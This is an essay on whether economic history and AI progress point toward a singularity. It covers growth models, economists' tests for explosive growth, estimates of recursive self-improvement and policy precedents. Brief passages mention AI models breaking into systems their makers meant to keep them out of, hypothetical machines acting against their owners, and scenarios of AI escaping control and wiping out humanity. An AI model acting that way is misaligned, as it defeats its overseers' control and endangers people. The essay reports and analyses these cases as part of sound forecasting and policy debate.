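Population growth slowed because of the demographic transition, the shift from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives. Death rates fall first, as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improve. Parents keep having as many children as before for a generation or more, so the population surges. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows. This took a century in much of Europe. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960, fewer than two by the mid-1980s and about 0.7 by 2023.

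In Kremer's terms, the feedback loop broke because more output no longer led to more people. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall in births came from better child survival, women's education and wages, the cost of schooling, or contraception. Whatever the mix of causes, higher incomes no longer led parents to have more children. Condorcet had expected this change, while Malthus had thought the old pattern would always hold.

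Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate by half and bring the average family down to a little above two children. The world average has since fallen to about that number per woman. China's one-child policy and other coercive programmes account for part of the decline, but most of it happened because couples wanted smaller families.

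Scott Alexander made the economic argument in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different points in history. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in this century, but they leave the line around 1960. He argues that economic growth had always led to more people, and therefore more inventors and more growth, until the demographic transition broke the link between economic growth and population growth.

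The horizontal axis of Alexander's graph shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which gives the ninety years from 1920 to 2010 as much room as the nine hundred years before them. He says that he chose 2020 arbitrarily, and that a graph with the size of the economy in place of the date shows a similar pattern, so the straight line isn't just a result of the scale. But the year in his title is too early, because population growth did not peak until 1968 and growth in world output did not slow until 1973.

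"Cancelled" may also be too strong. A richer world can now produce more ideas without having more people. Rich countries have fewer children but send more of them to university, and they have many times more researchers than in 1960. This has kept output growing, though growth has not accelerated further.

### Roodman's random histories

Economists and forecasters have interpreted the long-run record of world output in at least three ways, which differ on the place of the Industrial Revolution in it. Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated it as part of a single acceleration. His data on gross world product start in 10,000 BCE, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion. On a graph scaled so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line, the figures lie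 close to the line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become "gentle ripples on a long-term climb".

A smooth curve does not account for plagues and wars, so Roodman added chance. In his model the economy still tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks push it up and down, with lasting effects. A bad century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly. He ran the model 10,000 times from the Stone Age to see what other histories were possible. In an initial batch of twenty runs, one took off by 3000 BCE and some still had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date at which the economy became infinite was 1527. If the model is right, something like the Industrial Revolution was almost bound to happen, but chance largely determined when.

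Started from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite, with a range of 16 years either way. Roodman estimates b at about 0.55, which is well below Kremer's 1 but still high enough to produce an infinity. On a smooth curve with that b and that date, the world economy would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output had doubled since 2000, which is an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

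Roodman then asked how surprising the Industrial Revolution would have been to someone with the model and the earlier data. He fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and ran it forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the runs. That alone is weak evidence against the model, since one result in twenty should be that high. But when he added the 1820 figure and ran the model on to 1870, the actual result was again above the 90th percentile, and so was the result for 1913. If the model were correct, the chance of three such results in a row somewhere among the fourteen dates he tested would be about 1%. At four dates since 1990, actual output was unusually low compared with the model's runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model is not flexible enough for an event so large and sudden.

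Even on the best case for one long acceleration, the Industrial Revolution was more than a minor fluctuation. It looks like one on Roodman's graph, but his own test shows that the rise was steeper than the earlier trend predicted.

His better argument for taking hyperbolic growth seriously is that it follows from fairly ordinary economics. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, people then add four units to each input instead of one, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. One more round raises output to 1,764. Growth speeds up each round, from fourfold to ninefold to forty-ninefold.

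Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich people become. Solow had distinguished between a quantity that eventually passes any limit and one that does so "before Christmas". His assumption fits the steady growth of rich countries over the past century, but it fits the past ten thousand years much less well, because technology did not improve at a fixed rate over that period.

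### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson interprets the record as a series of growth modes, long periods with a roughly constant doubling time, separated by jumps to much faster growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two versions of this model to estimates going back two million years. One adds up four exponential curves, while the other uses three and lets each new mode take over from the last either quickly or slowly. He revised the paper in 2000 and gave rounder numbers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

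| Mode | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 900 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the 2008 article, Hanson calls the Industrial Revolution "an event worthy of the name 'singularity'" and says there was at least one earlier case, the start of farming. By singularity he means an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by rapid change. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, in both cases less time than the economy had previously taken to double. By this standard, a change that takes three hundred years is abrupt for an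 economy that doubles every nine hundred years, even though it spans ten or more generations.

Hanson keeps modified versions of two of Vinge's criteria, speed and scale, and measures speed against the previous era instead of a human life. He does not require a superhuman cause or a failure of understanding.

Hanson's four curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But four curves have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three at most, so the curves should fit better whichever account is true. The unnamed mode is more troubling, because it dominates from 1730 to 1903, the period of the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson admits that it seems to be there only because the transition was too gradual for a simple sum of curves. The three-curve version, which he preferred, handles the slow transition without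 an extra mode by making industry's true doubling time 6.3 years and having industry outweigh the older economy only in 2020. World output has not been speeding up towards that rate, and its latest doubling took nineteen years.

Hanson suggests that the new mode was the spread of organised science. On this reading, that spread was the singularity, and steam engines were one of its products. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. If a small sector grows at a steady fast rate inside a large, slow-growing economy, it barely affects the total until it has become a big part of it, and then the whole economy seems to speed up. Hanson calls the evidence weak, and one match between doubling times is indeed not much to go on.

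A series of separate growth modes can also reach infinity in a finite time. If every mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, the industrial mode lasts 150 years, the next a year and a half, and the one after that about five days. However many modes follow, they all end within 152 years of the start of the industrial era. Roodman makes this point in a comment on a post by Ben Garfinkel, though Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series of modes.

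### How good are the early figures?

Any claim about the shape of growth over ten thousand years depends on knowing roughly how many people were alive in, say, 5000 BCE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel, a researcher who studies risks from AI, traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

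The other data sets are less independent than they look. Many of them draw on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used it, DeLong took his early populations from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his series from DeLong. Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out. Agreement between these series shows mainly that they share a source. The output figures depend on a further assumption, because DeLong calculated early incomes from population growth rates.

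Plausible errors in these figures can change whether growth appears to have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. In the series that DeLong (1998) takes from Kremer, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. It doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which looks like acceleration. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, which is 50% more but well within the range of scholars' estimates, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slows down.

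Garfinkel concludes that the growth rate certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence of an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well. He thinks farming and industrial societies grew in different ways. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and got their energy from plants and animals, while industrial countries had fossil fuels and later organised research. Even the surge in population between 1500 and 1800 may owe a lot to a historical accident, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, rather than to any law of growth.

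Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the early data are very poor, but argued that they therefore can't count against a smooth acceleration either. He added that in the period with the best data, since 1500, growth accelerated over several centuries. He also objected that Garfinkel's long list of differences between farming and industrial economies makes a sudden break harder to explain. Seven causes that change independently should produce gradual change, so a sudden break requires an explanation of why they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that some of the causes are linked, and gave Robert Allen's account of high wages and cheap coal as an example.

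Roodman's objection was more technical. Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model, where b is 1. But any b above zero eventually gives a singularity, so rejecting 1 doesn't rule one out. This is a good point about the test, but it does little to support the case for hyperbolic growth. When Garfinkel estimated b from the population figures up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both zero, meaning plain exponential growth, and positive values that would have led to a singularity.

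I think Garfinkel is right about the evidence. His position is also the easier one to defend, because he claims only that a single break is about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. The best long series for one country slightly supports him. Bouscasse and colleagues found no growth in English productivity for more than three centuries before 1600, whereas a long acceleration should have produced a little. However, England was only a small part of the world, and its population was recovering from plague for much of that time. Garfinkel also can't show that the Industrial Revolution was a "one-off". He can treat it as the only event of its kind in the period with decent records, but that period covers only a few centuries out of ten thousand years.

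### What an infinite forecast means

No population or economy can become infinite. These curves reach infinity because they extend a rule that held for small values of Y to every larger value. For von Foerster's formula, we can calculate when this becomes impossible. About a quarter of the world's people are women of childbearing age. If each of them had a baby every year, roughly the most that the length of pregnancy allows, and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from the end of 2022, when it gives a population of about 46 billion.

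In the hyperbolic equation, an invention also improves production everywhere as soon as somebody thinks of it, but in reality people need years to build factories and learn new methods. Roodman notes that if growth happens in steps, as in his example of 1, 4 and 36, output becomes enormous but never infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, output in the model shot upwards and then collapsed.

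The infinity is a sign that the theory has failed, as is the infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole. The equation also cannot describe the world after the date at which it reaches infinity. For example, von Foerster's formula gives no real number for 14 November 2026.

A projected infinity carries some information, because a trend that would become infinite in 2026 has to break before then. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that such points foreshadow "an important transition or change of regime". That seems too dramatic for population. The change began in the 1960s, sixty years before the date in the formula, when people started having smaller families.

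## How do the criteria change forecasts about AI?

The 1960 population curve's forecast failed because higher incomes stopped leading to more children. Growth could accelerate again if AI systems supplied new ideas, as a growing population once did. But a forecast that AI will bring "a singularity" may mean that the economy will grow much faster or that machines will far exceed the best human minds, and evidence for the first often has little bearing on the second. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) defines the Singularity purely as economic growth so rapid that standard economics can't make sense of it. Vinge might have called the same event a glut of technical riches rather than a singularity.

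### Three extrapolations

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a rate that doubles it every 23 years. At 30% a year it would double every 2.6 years.

The simplest forecast continues the recent trend. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls this the standard story. Its main support is that income per head in the richest economies has grown steadily, by about 2% a year, for 150 years. If world output keeps growing at 3% a year, it will be about nine times as large in 2100 as now. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown the experts growth figures only for the twentieth century and told them nothing about AI.

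Without AI, even 3% growth may be optimistic. Rich countries have kept growth steady by employing ever more researchers, and that will get harder as populations stop growing. Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

Hanson's series of growth modes suggests that steady growth will end in another jump. If the next mode shortened the current doubling time, which he puts at fifteen years, by as large a factor as farming or industry did, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Even doubling every three months would make it sixteen times as large after a year. Two earlier jumps are a very small sample for predicting the size of a third, let alone its date.

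In the remaining reading, the Industrial Revolution was part of a single long acceleration in growth that paused in the twentieth century and could resume. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047, but curves like his imply faster growth today than the world has. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. When he starts from the actual growth rate, explosive growth arrives about forty years later than such curves predict.

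What AI automates may determine which of the last two forecasts it would fulfil. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that if machines did all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise to a much higher rate, which looks like one of Hanson's jumps. If machines also did the research, growth would keep accelerating, as in Roodman's model, because more output would fund more machine researchers, who would produce more ideas.

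Forecasts also depend on how the Industrial Revolution fits the historical record. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if it was an aberration, new technologies can sometimes change the course of the world economy by themselves. If it began a growth mode, we should expect slower growth for now than continuous acceleration predicts, and perhaps a much faster mode later. Garfinkel's work suggests that the early records are too poor to settle the matter. In that case, history supports only what Davidson calls the ignorance story, that growth has changed pace before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another change. This is a reason to keep an open mind about 2100, but not a basis for predicting when a change would happen.

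### The Industrial Revolution as a unit of measurement

Holden Karnofsky (2016), of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for powerful AI that would not commit him to one kind of machine. He defined AI as transformative if it changes the world at least about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition keeps something of the scale of change Vinge described, but does not require superhuman intelligence to cause it. A system could be transformative without exceeding humans at everything, or without being a mind.

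Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The bar is higher than it sounds, since people often call successful gadgets transformative. By Muehlhauser's historical measures, even the Black Death would not meet the definition.

Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra quantified the idea by defining transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. A rise to 30% would match an earlier tenfold increase, from 0.3% a year to 3%, which took a few hundred years.

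Karnofsky's definition, though, depends on the size of a change rather than its speed. World income per head has risen fourteenfold since 1820. If it grew 30% a year, it would rise fourteenfold again in ten years, and at 5% a year that would take 54 years. The slower rise would be as large as the Industrial Revolution's but would never come near the threshold for explosive growth.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The growth rate this implies depends on how one measures the Industrial Revolution. If it spans the two centuries from 1820, when income rose fourteenfold, the AI version would take twenty years. If "ten times bigger" means that income rises 140-fold, it grows by about 28% a year, close to Davidson's threshold. If it means ten times as many doublings,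 income doubles about every six months. With the textbook dates, 1760 to 1830, and the estimate that British incomes rose by 25% in that time, the comparison implies a rise of 250% in seven years, or about 20% a year. All three rates are enormous, but a finance ministry could not use the comparison without knowing which one Hassabis meant.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in American statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021). He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, a doubling time of just under four years.

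Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Economic growth had not sped up to match, and he argues that it need not, because information can't replace goods such as food. Its effect on growth depends on how easily it can replace other things. If households and firms switch to information as it gets cheaper, it comes to dominate the economy, which then grows at the same pace as information. If they can't switch, they spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still expensive. Computing could become a thousand times cheaper, but if a nurse can still visit only eight patients a day, nursing will take a growing share of spending, and its slow productivity growth will hold back the whole economy.

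He ran seven tests, and five gave evidence against a singularity. Consumers were not shifting their spending towards the industries with the fastest productivity growth. Productivity was not accelerating. Capital goods were not getting cheaper at an increasing rate, and the stock of capital was falling slowly relative to output, when he expected it to rise. Hourly pay across the economy grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s but only 1.1% a year after that.

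The other two tests were positive. Capital was taking a growing share of income, and information was becoming a larger part of the capital stock. But software, for example, had risen only from 0.7% of private capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012. Nordhaus calculated that at such rates, both trends would take a century or more to produce a singularity.

One reply was that the statistics missed the benefits of free services such as search engines and maps. Nordhaus valued the time that Americans spent on the Internet for their own purposes and got about 0.7% of national income in 2015. Spread over the twenty years since 1995, that would add only 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, so he seems right that free services are too small to hide explosive growth.

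Davidson accepts that the tests make explosive growth unlikely within about two decades of his report. He is less sure about the period after that, because nobody knows how long before an explosion the signs would appear. Britain's experience suggests they can be faint. By Crafts and Harley's low estimates, British incomes hardly grew before 1800, even though Watt was selling steam engines and cotton mills were spreading through Lancashire. An economist running similar tests on Britain's economy in 1800 would probably have found nothing unusual.

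In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compared twelve American indicators with the ranges expected from their records before 2020. A reading in the top 5% of the range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. Six indicators were neutral, including output and productivity growth, while four were mild and two were strong. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". Six indicators reached at least the mild level, more than the two or three expected by chance, but several of them measure closely related things. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private capital, had both been rising for years. The lab's method assumes that trends stopped in 2010, so an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence.

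The lab dropped three of Nordhaus's indicators, one of them because its economists disagree with him about what a singularity would look like. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The lab's economists think each machine would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. Nordhaus counted the slow fall observed in that ratio as evidence against a singularity, but on their view it is at least in the right direction.

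Sources disagree about even a single year's productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, put the figure at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens the recent growth to that of 2009, when employers cut labour faster than output, and finds little resemblance to the 1990s boom. By July, Brynjolfsson's lab reported no break in labour productivity. Even at 2.7% a year, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

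### How strong is the loop?

The newest economic work looks for a singularity's cause, Good's loop, instead of its effects on national income. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would speed up without more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and keep "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

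In their basic model, better algorithms make more capable AI, which does more research, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

r × p × c > 1

where r is the progress in algorithms that a given increase in research effort buys, p is the extra research effort from a more capable model, and c is the extra capability from better algorithms. (All three are elasticities, which compare percentage changes.) They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For c they use 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. So p has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

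Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to keep up its pace unaided, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold that would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

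The calculation probably overstates the average gain, since people tend to exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and engineering is only part of research. But an average can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been growing. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. On this model, machines that can design better machines lead to an explosion only if the gains are large enough, whereas Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. By present estimates, the gains are a little over half of what is needed for even an acceleration.

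Several things could also weaken the loop once it is running. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, which need chips however clever the researcher is. Training data may run short. Local opposition stopped at least twenty American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The acceleration might also be confined to software, mathematics and other fields where a machine can check its own answers. AI could then improve very quickly at designing algorithms but have much less effect on hospitals or building sites.

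The two METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it to mean different things. Some use it for any contribution that AI makes to AI research, others only for growth faster than exponential, and others for a process that runs without people. Much the same problem makes "singularity" a poor name for a forecast.

### Two futures

Suppose AI becomes a very good assistant and world output grows by 10% a year from 2030 to 2050, with people directing the work throughout. Output would double about every seven years and end up nearly seven times as large. China grew about that fast for three decades, but it did so by catching up with countries that were already rich.

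Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a machine that far exceeds the best humans at all intellectual work, but measured output keeps growing by 3% a year. Growth could stay at that rate because the owners kept the machine inside the laboratory for security, its medicines spent years in clinical trials, and the factories it designed took time to build.

| Vinge's condition | Growth of 10% under human direction | Superhuman AI, little extra growth |
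|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence causes the transition | No | The mind exists, but may not yet have caused one |
| Prior understanding fails | No; the boom is a surprise, but people can follow it | Probably, at least about what the machine will do |
| The change is fast | Yes, by any earlier standard for the world | Unknown |
| Scale of the rise of humans | No | Not yet |
| Humans lose control | No | Possible, and output figures might not reveal it |

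The boom meets neither of Vinge's defining conditions, and its growth falls short of Nordhaus's 20% threshold and Davidson's 30%. Yet a journalist could reasonably call it a singularity in Kurzweil's sense. If it lasted another decade, it would match the Industrial Revolution in scale and count as transformative by Karnofsky's definition.

The silent machine would not show up in any of the economists' measures. Whether it causes a Singularity in Vinge's sense depends on what it does next. If it only proves theorems in isolation, it causes no transition. If it acts against its owners, the change could be over before that quarter's economic statistics are published. Nordhaus's results are therefore little reassurance to someone worried about Vinge's Singularity, and a forecast of an economic boom is no reason to think that machines will escape control.

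### Is Vinge's forecast on course?

In 1993 Vinge said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far from superhuman in his sense. His defenders could say that people already had the means by then, but nobody can check this until somebody creates such an intelligence. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which is still four years away.

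AI developers' own figures show how much of the work of building AI their systems now do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in the post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The programmer Simon Willison joked that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's older name for its goal.

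In a post on the pace of AI development the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. The share can't keep multiplying at that rate because it can't exceed 100%, and the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

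Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of judgement in AI research in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50%, or parity, for the models of 2025. Vinge's condition was that machines far exceed the best humans at intellectual work. Being somewhat better than a researcher at choosing the next step also falls far short of that.

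Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Clark and the forecasters could both be right if AI took over the research but faced the same shortages of chips and data as people do.

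Makrehchi proposes tests that bear on two of Vinge's other conditions. One is whether simple rules still predict how well AI systems perform. So far they do, since scores have risen almost in a straight line with each tenfold increase in computing power. But predicting a score is easier than predicting behaviour, and OpenAI could not have used those rules to predict that its models would break into Hugging Face. Another test is whether systems improve their own training without human oversight. Developers say they don't yet, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement could increase the risk of people losing control.

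So Vinge's forecast could still come true, but much would have to happen in the time left. If OpenAI meets its target for an automated researcher, less than three years of his range will remain for that researcher to lead to something far beyond human ability. Vinge thought this last step could take hours, so he would have considered that enough time. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the loop is currently too weak for the step to happen that fast.

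### Which precedent should governments use?

Governments have to choose policies before they know what kind of event is coming, and they tend to reason from precedent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use industrial precedents. They expect AI to have large effects, as electricity and computers did, and to spread about as slowly, because organisations have to rebuild their routines around it. According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. They also doubt that self-improvement will produce a superintelligence, because most obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the machine, and a better design cannot remove them.

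American factories are a good example of how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Twenty years later they supplied about half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the new motors.

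If AI follows that course, governments will have decades to adjust and learn from their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for many kinds of shock, since nobody can foresee a technology's social effects from its design. Makrehchi, who also draws on the industrial parallel, recommends retraining, insurance against lost wages and competition policy.

The best-known opposing case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in the same year. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems far exceed their makers, and rivalry between the United States and China discourages either from slowing down. In the worse ending, the AI systems wipe out humanity. The appropriate precedent for this is the rise of humans, as it was for Vinge. Chimpanzees had no chance to regulate humans, and they survive where people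 leave them forest. Industrial societies, by contrast, could write factory laws because lawmakers were more intelligent than the machines.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a machine has to spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous. Slow adoption would protect people from a technology that does its harm in use, like the car, but much less from a superhuman system in a laboratory, which might need only a network connection to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superior intelligence gives less power than people imagine. They argue that forecasting human affairs isn't like chess, and that trained people with fairly simple tools already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible. That is plausible for elections and wars, but less reassuring for computer security, where OpenAI's models have already got into systems their makers meant to keep them out of.

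A government that wrongly treats AI like the Industrial Revolution will wait for harm before it acts. Parliament took 45 years to legislate a ten-hour day, and it could still act that late only because Britain still had a Parliament and mill workers to petition it. The precedent is also less reassuring if we count the people whom industrial armies conquered.

If a government wrongly uses the rise of humans as its model for AI, it may put the technology in the hands of a few licensed companies, hold back medicines and other benefits, and give those companies, or itself, a dangerous amount of power. It may also neglect ordinary harms that a treaty on superintelligence would not address. Brynjolfsson has found, for example, that AI is already hurting young workers in the occupations most exposed to it.

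The first mistake could be permanent, so it deserves more weight than its probability alone suggests. This argument has limits because people can imagine a small chance of catastrophe from almost any technology, and no government could guard against them all. Makrehchi would apply ordinary audits and liability to most uses, and reserve capability thresholds, independent audits, staged release and kill switches for the most extreme. Much of this would be sensible whichever precedent applies.

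The compromise doesn't work for deciding whether companies should publish their most capable models for anyone to run. The industrial precedent supports allowing it, because more people can then study the models, find their faults and build defences, and no single company controls them. On the other view, it is the one thing a government must prevent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Parliament could tighten the factory laws every few years as it learned more.
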